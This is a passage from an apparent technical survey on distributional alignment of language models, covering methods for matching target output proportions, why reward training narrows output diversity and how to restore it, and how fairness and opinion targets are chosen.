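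The weights in the second step minimise one measure, the KL divergence of p from the trained model. Go, Korbak and colleagues extended the algorithm to a family of measures in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023). They found no single best choice, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, often beat the KL divergence by a wide margin.

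### Scoring each sample against its group

Each run of Generation with Distributional Control trains a model toward one target. To follow whatever proportions a user types in, a model needs training on many targets. GRPO looks well suited to this, since it already samples a group of outputs for each prompt, and an overseer can compare the group's proportions with the ones in the prompt.

However, the result of that comparison cannot serve as a single score r for the whole group. GRPO would subtract the group's mean from each output's score, leaving r − r = 0, as with the eight biographies. Arabi and colleagues tried such a shared score for ten steps and recorded a gradient of zero at every step.

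Suppose the target is a fair coin and four samples come out heads, heads, heads, tails. The heads and the tail need different scores, because the group has too many heads and too few tails. Arabi and colleagues derive such scores from MMD², which here is the sum of the squared gaps π(x) − q(x) between the model's distribution π and the target q. A small increase in π(x) changes this sum at the rate 2(π(x) − q(x)). A score of 2(q(x) − π(x)) for outcome x therefore pushes the sum down. Nobody knows π(x) exactly, but the other samples in the group provide an estimate. This gives the *witness advantage* of sample i, named after MMD's witness function:

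$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here q(x_i) is the target share of the sample's outcome, and p̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is the share of the *other* samples that have the same outcome.

For each head in the example, two of the other three samples are heads, so its score is 2 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1/3. For the tail, none of the other three samples is a tail, so its score is 2 × (1/2 − 0) = +1. The four scores add up to zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing. Training therefore makes heads less likely and tails more likely. If the group had contained one head and three tails, the head would have scored +1.

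Arabi and colleagues prove that before GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, the average update points exactly in the direction that reduces MMD² fastest, for any group of two or more. Subtracting the mean biases the update towards fewer outcomes, because each sample also affects the scores of the others. This bias shrinks as groups grow. For a 70/30 target, the optimum under their formula is 80/20 with groups of four and 70.3/29.7 with groups of 64, the size they used. With groups of two, the optimum is always to give the more likely outcome. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the size of the score shows how far the model is from its target.

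The method works only if the model's samples already vary somewhat. If all four samples in a group are heads, each scores −1, and subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. GPT-4o gave the same answer to the 70/30 prompt 200 times out of 200, and a model that one-sided would rarely produce a group it could learn from.

### Two simpler scores that fall short

One way to avoid the cancellation is to split the samples into subgroups. Arabi and colleagues drew 256 samples for a prompt, divided them into four subgroups of 64, gave every sample in a subgroup the same score, and subtracted the average of the four scores. The resulting advantages are crude, because a sample with an outcome the model already produces too often gets the same advantage as a sample in its subgroup with an outcome the model produces too rarely.

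Like other losses computed on small samples, the subgroup score is biased. For some targets, a model that ignores the rare outcomes gets a higher expected reward than a perfect sampler. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 others share the remaining 10%. Over 64 draws, the expected distance from the target is 0.106 for a perfect sampler and 0.100 for a model that always gives the common outcome. In training with subgroup scores, the median error on the main training targets stayed at 0.55.

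Another simplification replaces each outcome's score with its sign, +1 for "too rare" and −1 for "too common". This worked about as well as the full witness advantage on most targets, but it failed on *Zipf* distributions, where a few outcomes are common and a long tail of others is rare. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% is either absent from the other 63 samples or makes up at least 1.6% of them. The sign therefore depends only on whether another sample matches, not on the target. The outcome's average score stays positive until the model produces it about 1.1% of the time, roughly ten times too often. On the Zipf training targets, the median distance ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full score.

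### How much of the skill carries over

The main run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about an hour on one GPU. It used 80 targets from five families: biased coins and the binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf distributions. Arabi and colleagues report *excess* error, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The table gives medians, and its first two rows leave out the Zipf targets. The last column gives results for a supervised method trained on the same targets.

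| Test | Untrained | Witness advantage | Excess error removed | Supervised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% | 0.053 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% | 0.094 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% | 0.406 |

For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model's chance of producing heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. The largest remaining errors among the training families were on binomial and Poisson targets. On the hardest of these, the draws were typically 7 to 15 times as spread out as they should be, about the same as before training.

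The 67% is good evidence that the model learned to use the numbers in the prompt. The 36% is harder to interpret. It is better than any change of decoding could achieve, since even choosing the temperature for each target with knowledge of the right answer removed only 19% of the error. Untrained models with up to 8 billion parameters did worse than the untrained small one. But the gains were uneven. Error fell from 0.61 to 0.14 on the logarithmic series, which falls steadily like the geometric distributions used in training, but did not fall at all on a family of distributions for the number of empty boxes.

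Other comparisons also suggest that part of the gain on new families comes from something simpler than accurate sampling. Training on a single geometric target removed 33% of the excess error on new families, as much as training on 240 targets from fifteen families. But the model trained on one target ignored the parameter in the prompt and did worse than the untrained model on two of the five new families. The subgroup score, which had failed on the main training targets, removed 25% to 31% of the excess error on new families. This is statistically hard to distinguish from the 34% to 39% that the witness advantage removed in the same comparison.

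Results were stronger on tasks closer to real use. In a separate set of runs, Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw coloured balls from urns and to answer opinion questions as people from different countries would. Every prompt listed at most six options with their probabilities. They then tested the model on the book preferences of demographic groups, a task it had not been trained on. Training removed 61% to 72% of the excess error across three runs and brought the median down from 0.48 to about 0.15. Without this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an error of 0.32.

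This is a new subject in a familiar format, with every probability stated in the prompt. A prompt for a new family instead gives a formula or a description from which the model has to work out the probabilities, which may be why transfer was better here. However, the model did not depend entirely on the stated numbers. When the researchers removed them from the urn and opinion prompts, so that the model had to infer the shares from the urn's contents or the respondent's country, training still reduced the excess error by 56% to 69%.

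### Learning from the target directly

The supervised method in the last column of the table does not wait for the model to produce an outcome before correcting it. For each prompt it minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_x q(x) \log \pi(x),$$

which is lowest when π equals q. Every outcome with a positive target share gets a push, including those the model never samples.

The same loss also works with one example at a time. A developer can draw a single outcome from the target, train the model on it as the correct answer, and repeat with fresh draws. The average loss over these draws equals the original loss. This method works, unlike labeling the model's outputs one at a time, because the examples come from the desired population. If the target is 70% A, about 70% of the examples are A.

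In Arabi and colleagues' comparison, cross-entropy fitted the training families more closely than the witness advantage did, but it lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 23 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The main witness run changed neither score by more than the noise, although the run on urns and opinions lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. Part of the difference comes from the training recipe. The cross-entropy run had no penalty for moving away from the original model, its learning rate was five times as high, and the researchers did not tune it to preserve other abilities.

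Baldelli and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each of twelve models, which had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, and the training set covered 24 families of distributions. One version of the method trained on sampled numbers, as described above. The other calculated the right probability for every next token. For example, suppose a model that writes one digit at a time has to draw a whole number from 1 to 20, with each number equally likely. It should begin with "1" 55% of the time, because eleven of the twenty numbers start with that digit. After the "1", it should stop or add any of the ten digits, each with a probability of 1/11.

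Both versions typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four, both on new parameters and on twelve families kept out of training. One of those families has four separate peaks, while no training family has more than one peak inside its range. Training also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language. When asked for a random city, food or animal, eight of the twelve models gave more varied answers after training, but three of the smaller models gave less varied ones.

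Transfer was weaker when the proportions were one requirement among several. The researchers asked for multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. Most models placed the answers more evenly, but the token-by-token version made seven models more likely to write questions in an unusable format.

This training also had a drawback. A combined score on five general tests fell in nine of the twelve models under either version, and arithmetic scores fell most. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that practice on short, direct answers may discourage models from reasoning at length. But two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, improved on the combined score under both versions.

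*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tests a related supervised method on tasks from sources outside its training data. It reports that the tuned models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with base and instruction-tuned models. They usually matched the base models at adapting to examples in the prompt, and sometimes beat them, so the method largely restores an ability that was lost in instruction tuning.

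### When nobody can list the outcomes

Arabi and colleagues trained only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model in Baldelli and colleagues' study had 27 billion. Neither result shows how a leading commercial model would respond. The witness advantage also requires a program that assigns each answer to one of a finite set of outcomes, which is easy for answers such as "heads" or "17". Arabi and colleagues propose extending it to free text by replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and describing the target through example responses, but they have not tested this.

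A developer could instead sort free text into categories, as Khalifa and colleagues did with biographies, and score the categories. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses GRPO to match a stated distribution over categories while also rewarding success at the task, and applies this to mathematics in several human languages and code in several programming languages. Without the task reward, a badly written biography of a woman would earn as much credit as a good one. A category score also doesn't measure variety within a category. If the target were half women, a model could score perfectly on proportions by repeating one woman's life in that half of its biographies. Generation with Distributional Control rules this out by seeking the distribution closest to the original model's that meets the target, while in GRPO only the KL penalty discourages it.

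## Why does reward training reduce diversity, and what restores it?

Often nobody can say how common each kind of output should be. A person who asks for a story has no target distribution in mind, and an overseer may want only that repeated stories differ. Reward training tends to make them more alike. The policy that maximises its objective often produces a narrow range of outputs, its updates reinforce outputs that are already common, and the people who judge outputs tend to prefer familiar text. These causes are separate, so fixing one may not fix the others.

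### Small differences in reward

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so the ratio between two outputs a and b becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

When the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. For two outputs that start out equally likely, the table shows the ratio of the better-scoring output's probability to the other's after training.

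| β | Rewards differ by 0.01 | Rewards differ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Reward training commonly uses a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. If a reward model scores one story 0.81 and another 0.80, and both were equally likely before training, a fully optimized model at that setting produces the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. Few readers could defend the 0.01 difference in score.

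Choosing β carefully helps only a little. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one output has a reward of 1.0 and another 0.75, but the second starts out 6.7 times as likely. At β = 0.15, the second output is still slightly more common. At β = 0.10, the first is 1.8 times as common as the second, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as common. Both outputs stay common only within a narrow range of β.

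### Common outputs get more of the learning signal

Training also reinforces a common output more often than an equally good rare one. In the earlier example, 30% of a model's biographies were badly written, and the good ones included six lives of men for every life of a woman. If training follows the formula of Sinha and colleagues until only 3% are badly written, the ratio of men to women among the good biographies rises from 6 to about 19, and good lives of women fall from 10% to about 5% of all biographies. The ratio grows more slowly than in the exponential divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantage of good writing shrinks as bad writing disappears.

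Sampling makes lost diversity hard to recover, because training cannot reinforce a solution that it does not sample. If training draws a group of 16 outputs for each prompt, a solution with a 1% probability is absent from 85% of the groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a solution's expected contribution to the updates approaches zero as the solution becomes rare.

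### Raters who prefer familiar text

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators also tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that fits their preferences perfectly will have the same *typicality bias*, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

The formula for the optimum shows how much damage the bias can do. Suppose raters in effect add a bonus of α log π₀(y) for familiarity. The best policy is then proportional to

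$$\pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr).$$

If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and two equally good outputs that start at a ratio of 3 to 1 end at 9 to 1. If β falls to 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the ratio is about 177,000 to 1.

Training on example texts can narrow a model's outputs before any reward training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. It also cites evidence that training on examples preserves diversity and that preference training with DPO reduces it. But Jang and colleagues found that an OLMo model got worse at making random draws at both stages, so the stage that reduces diversity most probably varies with the model and its data.

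### How alike are recent models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests, based on real users' queries, to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They converted the responses into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the similarity of each pair of responses on a scale with a maximum of 1. Among 25 leading models, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

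Models from different companies also resembled one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching".

These figures need a better baseline than the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, so some of the repetition is real. But for pairs from different models, the lower end of Jiang and colleagues'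 range is no higher than the similarity of responses with different ideas.

Labelling the ideas directly gives stronger evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Among 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, 90.2% of responses did. However, responses about time were among the least varied of twelve topics. The river comparison is also at least as old as Heraclitus, and neither group measured how often people choose it.

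Problems with several correct solutions avoid some of this ambiguity, because a program can check each answer and identify which solution it uses. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of such problems, and compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning. The variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After one form of training, that number fell to as few as 22.

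Leading models from mid-2026 also gave little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly on all eight attempts, but found only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. More attempts helped little. On the Python problems, which have several hundred known solutions on average, 512 attempts found only one to four of them. These tests do not isolate the effect of reward training, because the researchers could not test the same commercial models before that training.

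### What counts as a different answer?

The number of distinct correct answers in a sample depends on accuracy as well as variety. Suppose model A is right 25% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions, while model B is always right but uses one solution 90% of the time. In eight attempts, A finds 1.3 solutions on average and B finds 1.6, although B is less varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the chance that two correct answers differ, which is 0.50 for A and 0.18 for B. On the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench, seven leading models were right 99% of the time and averaged 0.23 on this measure. The most varied small model scored 0.57 but was right 27% of the time.

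Embeddings have a different weakness, which is that they can shift when the wording changes but the ideas do not. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the number of independent directions in which the pooled embeddings varied, roughly speaking, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The prompt made the most common idea less dominant among the responses that a labelling model could classify, but that model failed to classify about twice as many responses as before. A reward based on embeddings could therefore rise mostly because of new vocabulary.

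Some diversity measures give a whole set the lowest possible score if it contains a single duplicate. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* uses the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities between responses. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated responses and 0 for identical ones. In a larger set, one exact duplicate makes the determinant 0, however varied the other responses are.

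### Scoring a whole set

If an overseer can score the variety of a set, training can compare sets. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, call this *set reinforcement learning*. Every member of a set receives the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets from the same starting point. Comparing sets preserves the score that members share, which would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean within one set.

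Their *polychromic objective* multiplies a set's average reward by its diversity:

$$f = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\Bigr) \times d.$$

In their experiments, each set has four attempts, and d is the fraction of them that are distinct, or 0 if all four are the same. For example, three sets of attempts to cross a maze might score as follows.

| Set of four attempts | Average reward | Diversity | Score | Advantage |
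|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes by one route | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Three successes by two routes, one failure by another | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | +0.29 |
| One success and three failures, all by different routes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

The failed attempt in the middle row gets the same boost as the successes beside it. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because a failed attempt at a new route may lead to a successful one later. They prove that once a successful action is common enough, the objective stops concentrating further on that action alone.

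The product can also give a policy a higher score for sometimes answering wrongly. Suppose a problem has two correct answers and one wrong one. A policy that splits evenly between the correct answers has an expected score of 0.438. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its expected score rises to 0.453, because the wrong answer makes the sets more varied. In their paper on reward uncertainty, GX-Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of objective because its best policy may not earn the highest reward.

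Hamid and colleagues tested their method on small networks that follow instructions in simulated rooms. The table gives success rates on the layouts and missions used in training, first from the original starting points and then from other rooms. "Best other" is the highest rate among four standard methods in each test.

| Task | Original starts, best other | Original starts, polychromic | New starts, best other | New starts, polychromic |
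|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 73.4% | 80.2% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Pick up an object | 56.0% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Follow a sequence | 47.8% | 47.0% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Combined tasks | 38.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Four rooms | 92.6% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

Variety caused little or no loss in performance here, and it helped on all five tasks when the starting point changed. In a separate test of listing triangles in a graph, the method produced more new triangles than ordinary training but slightly fewer valid ones. The version for the simulated rooms has to restart from intermediate states, which is not possible in every real task.

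### Rewarding outputs that are unlike the others

Scoring each output separately assigns credit more precisely. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents Darling, which multiplies a response's quality by a measure of its distance from the other responses in its group. A learned classifier identifies which responses differ in more than wording. If three of four stories share a plot and each has a quality of 0.8, each differs from only one of the other three, so its score is a third of its quality, or 0.27. The fourth story has a different plot and keeps its full quality score, so it ranks above the others even if its quality is only 0.4.

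Darling gave the best quality and diversity of the methods compared when used to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The gains carried over to new requests for a general assistant in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two test sets from outside the training data.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, extend GRPO with rewards that depend on how often each answer appears in the group. Sinha and colleagues use a particularly simple rule of this kind, which divides an output's reward by the frequency of its outcome:

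$$\tilde r(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\hat p(y)}.$$

If six of eight correct answers use solution A and two use solution B, each A answer scores 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B answer scores 1/0.25 = 4. Both solutions now get the same total reward, so a common solution no longer gains from appearing more often, but a solution that does not appear still gets nothing. Subtracting the mean score of 2 gives advantages of −0.67 for each A answer and +2 for each B answer.

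In theory, training ends with each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers get zero reward, but it can be a poor target when they get a little. If two excellent answers each have a reward of 1 and a hundred weak ones each have a reward of 0.05, the weak answers make up 71% of outputs. Sinha and colleagues tested the rule on a grid with several equally good destinations. Compared with GRPO, it reduced the distance from the target distribution by 89% in two dimensions and 29% in four.

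Exact repeats are rare in long texts or images, so *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by the number of similar outputs, counting closer ones more heavily. The correction disappears if the range for similarity is so narrow that every output counts as unique, or so wide that all outputs count as the same. In a navigation test with four equally good regions, GRPO ended in a single region every time, while the scaled version ended in each one 24% to 26% of the time. Average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59. Much of that loss comes from the method's target distribution, because a policy that matched it perfectly would average only about 3.5.

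### The best of a set under several possible rewards

One can avoid measuring diversity altogether by admitting that the right reward is uncertain. Suppose half of users want a short proof and half want a detailed one. A model writes two proofs, and each user takes the better one. If the model writes a short proof with probability p, the chance that a random user gets the preferred kind is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - (1-p)^2\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - p^2\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + p(1-p).$$

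This is 0.50 for a model that always writes the same kind and 0.75 for one that writes each kind equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, ROSA, generalises this calculation. Under each possible reward function, it credits only the best output in the set, and the credit is that output's margin over the next best. If a set contains two equally good short proofs, neither gets credit for serving users who prefer short proofs, because those users would do just as well with only one of them.

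The proportions depend on both the weights on the reward functions and the size of the set. If 70% of users want short proofs, the best policy with sets of two writes short proofs 70% of the time. With sets of four, the same formula gives 57%, because a smaller share is enough to make at least one short proof likely. The best policy never produces an output that is bad under every reward function, unlike in the polychromic example.

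GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with four reward functions that preferred answers of different lengths. The model gave answers in all four length ranges, while an equally accurate model with ordinary training mostly used the middle ones. In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B with eight judges, only some of which had the right answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition not used in training, the ROSA models were more likely than models with ordinary training to find a correct answer within several attempts.

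*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rewards with several parts, such as the separate tests a program must pass. The model writes three answers in one reply, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. The method gives the parts random weights and rewards the reply for its best answer under each weighting. It matched or beat the strongest single-reward methods when a search could choose among many answers, and its advantage grew with the number of answers. With only one answer per reply, random weights would not reward variety, because the objective would reduce to an average reward.

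### Practising solutions that have become rare

The methods so far depend on the model's current samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues add a memory that stores one example of each correct solution the model has found, and they train on all the stored examples equally often, no matter how many times the model found each solution. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, their main version raised the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 90% over a standard method and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions.

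They also compared it with other diversity methods, whose gains were less consistent. For example, Anschel and colleagues' method multiplied the effective number of solutions by 2.9 on an ingredient-choosing task but did little on most others. The comparison used one very small model and a benchmark designed by the winning method's inventors. In two of three domains, a strong KL penalty preserved more diversity than the memory did, because the original model's outputs were already varied.

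When an option was removed from a problem, such as a colour from a graph or an ingredient from a plan, models trained with the memory were more likely to have at least one of eight earlier answers that still worked. The memory also helped when the training was repeated on harder versions of the tasks.

None of these experiments trains a model for variety on one kind of task and then tests it on an unrelated kind. The broadest evidence of transfer still comes from Baldelli and colleagues, who found that training with random numbers made most models more varied on everyday requests, though that training did not use a diversity reward.

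### Is narrowing a form of miscalibration?

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that confident falsehoods and repetitive writing are both forms of miscalibration. They compare a model's output with what it should match, which for open-ended requests is a reference distribution of valid responses. They describe the framework as diagnostic and do not claim that all failures share one root cause.

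The two problems overlap, because a model that has narrowed to one answer also appears certain of it when we measure its confidence from repeated samples. Comparing a model's outputs with a reference can also reveal too much diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, so increasing their diversity would make them worse.

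Calling both problems miscalibration is a useful description, but it does not provide a common training method. A proper scoring rule can teach calibration because it compares stated confidence with actual outcomes, whereas there is no comparable reference for the right mix of stories. A model could state perfectly calibrated confidence in every answer and still tell everyone the same story.

Narrowing is sometimes desirable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that if a model gives one answer and everyone knows how to score it, training for that score is reasonable. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that an alternative solution may be riskier or more expensive even if it passes the checker. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model always gives the first, a person who asks once gets the right answer 60% of the time. If it samples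 the answers in those proportions, the figure drops to 52%. But if the person can ask twice and check the results, sampling succeeds 76% of the time, while always giving the first answer still succeeds only 60% of the time.

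## Who sets the target, and which targets conflict?

Someone has to set a target proportion before any method can reach it. Labels on single cases don't supply that target, and counting the women in a thousand biographies doesn't either, because the count only measures their current share.

An overseer could ask for equal shares, match a population statistic or a survey result, or follow the user's request. A developer could also train the model on answers collected one at a time from many people, without anyone writing down a target.

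### Invented people

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated*, asked six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. The target could be women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), or an equal split (50%). The models overshot all three, but a model that wrote about women half the time would almost exactly match the last two and exceed the share of actual chief executives by 17 points.

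Ordinary fairness criteria do not determine which figure to use. Demographic parity compares how a system treats existing people from different groups, and calibration and equalised odds also require data on what those people went on to do. An invented chief executive has no sex until the model assigns one, and no true identity or outcome for the model to get wrong, so no single character is an error.

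Zheng and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a target has to argue for it. For a story that is simply set in a country, they choose the resident population as the target. They assume that everyone who lives in a place has an equal claim to appear in stories about it, so the target is the same for nurses as for chief executives. They reject the workforce share as a default because it reflects hiring barriers and discrimination, and accurate labour statistics don't show that fiction should reproduce the result. They would accept the workforce share for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction. They acknowledge that their assumption about residents is open to dispute.

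Equal shares need justification because they depend on how one draws the categories. Suppose a country's three religions have 80%, 15% and 5% of the population. Equal shares give each religion a third of the characters, so a member of the smallest gets 16 times as much weight as a member of the largest. If the overseer then splits the smallest religion into two denominations, their combined share rises from a third to a half, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

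Zheng and colleagues also generated 51,840 characters set in 12 places and compared their race, religion and sexual orientation with both population targets and equal shares. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, the models' average distances were 0.51 to 0.61 from the population targets and 0.46 to 0.56 from equal shares. Switching targets changed the distance in individual comparisons by about 0.3 on average, but the increases and decreases partly cancelled out in the models' averages. The ranking of the six models hardly changed, with only the last two swapping places, so the choice of target mattered more for judging a model in a particular setting than for ranking the models overall.

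### Letting the user choose

In *Who Defines Fairness*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let the person requesting an image choose the target. The user can ask for equal shares, enter other proportions, or have a language model look up statistics for a country or the world. The language model returns the proportions with its sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among these prompts in the chosen proportions. If the language model finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types.

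With equal shares as the target, one light skin type fell from 69% to 27% of the images for high-status jobs, and the two darkest types together rose from under 2% to 30%. The targets for occupations were for racial and ethnic groups, but the researchers measured skin tone, so these figures show a shift toward the target, not an exact match.

Nizam and Davis do not claim that any of the targets is correct. They also warn that a user could choose one that excludes people. Many people who type "a doctor" will have no proportions in mind, so the default will determine the proportions they get.

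### Learning opinions from single answers

With opinions, the target can come from the training data itself. Suppose 100 people with the same demographic profile answer a question, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. Each training example contains one person's answer, and the model learns to predict it using cross-entropy. As with examples drawn from a stated target, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, but here nobody has to calculate the 60%. Choosing the target then means choosing whom to ask. If most of the 100 live in cities and the profile doesn't record this, the model learns a mostly urban opinion.

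Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models this way on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments. They held out 40 of the experiments for testing. The distance in the table is how far, on average, probability must move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one, where 1 is the length of the scale. A random resample of the human answers was 0.125 away from the full set, so about 0.125 is the best one can expect.

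| Model | Distance from human answers | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on single answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on pairs with DPO | 0.181 | 74.0% |

The original Qwen model matched the human distributions no better than equal probabilities did. Training on single answers removed about two thirds of the avoidable distance from those distributions but made the model worse at predicting individuals. These two goals conflict. Suppose people's answers on a seven-point scale are evenly split between 3, 4 and 5. On the accuracy measure used here, which gives partial credit for near misses, a model that always predicts 4 scores 88.9%, while one that reproduces the split scores 85.2%. Another method trained the model on pairs,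 preferring a participant's real answer to one from someone with a different profile. It gave the best accuracy but improved the distribution less than training on single answers did.

Transfer was much better within a known experiment. When Kolluri and colleagues held out some of the experimental conditions, training reduced Llama-3-8B's distance on them from 0.219 to 0.077, which is within the sampling noise. On held-out questions, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.125.

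A method that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and corrects the distributions it produces. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression from the probability a model gives an answer to the share of people who chose it, then rescaled the corrected values to add up to 1. They tested 15 models on questions from three large surveys. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the correction helped in 94.8% of settings and raised the score by 16.3 points on average. One to ten example distributions were usually enough to fit the regression.

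The same correction applied to every group, but it did not help all of them. The next table gives averages over five models on a survey about science and health.

| Region | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The correction mostly helped groups that the models had matched poorly and hurt some that they had matched well. Few of the differences for individual groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test distributions. Much of Central Africa's gain came from one weak model, OLMo-2-7B, which rose from 38.0 to 79.0. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that a separate correction for each group would work better, but have not tested this.

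Surveys have errors that come from who responds and how the question is worded, and opinions change after the survey ends. Even an accurate survey is a suitable target only for some uses. A researcher piloting a questionnaire about vaccines wants the public's range of answers, while a patient who asks whether a vaccine is safe does not want an answer drawn at random from that range.

### Why calibration rules out equal average scores

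Two reasonable targets can be impossible to meet together. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score S, the stated chance of repaying, and let Y be 1 if the applicant repays. If the scores are calibrated within group g, then a fraction v of the group's members with score v repay. The group's average score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid g] = \sum_v v\,P(S = v \mid g) = \sum_v P(Y = 1 \mid S = v, g)\,P(S = v \mid g) = P(Y = 1 \mid g).$$

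The last term is the group's *base rate*, the share of its members who repay. If the base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, calibrated scores must average 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. If the lender instead gives both groups the same average score, m, it differs from the base rates by |m − 0.6| and |m − 0.4|, which add up to at least 0.2. Each group's calibration error is at least as large as this difference, so the two groups' errors add up to at least 20 points. A better model would not help, because even perfect forecasts average 60% and 40%.

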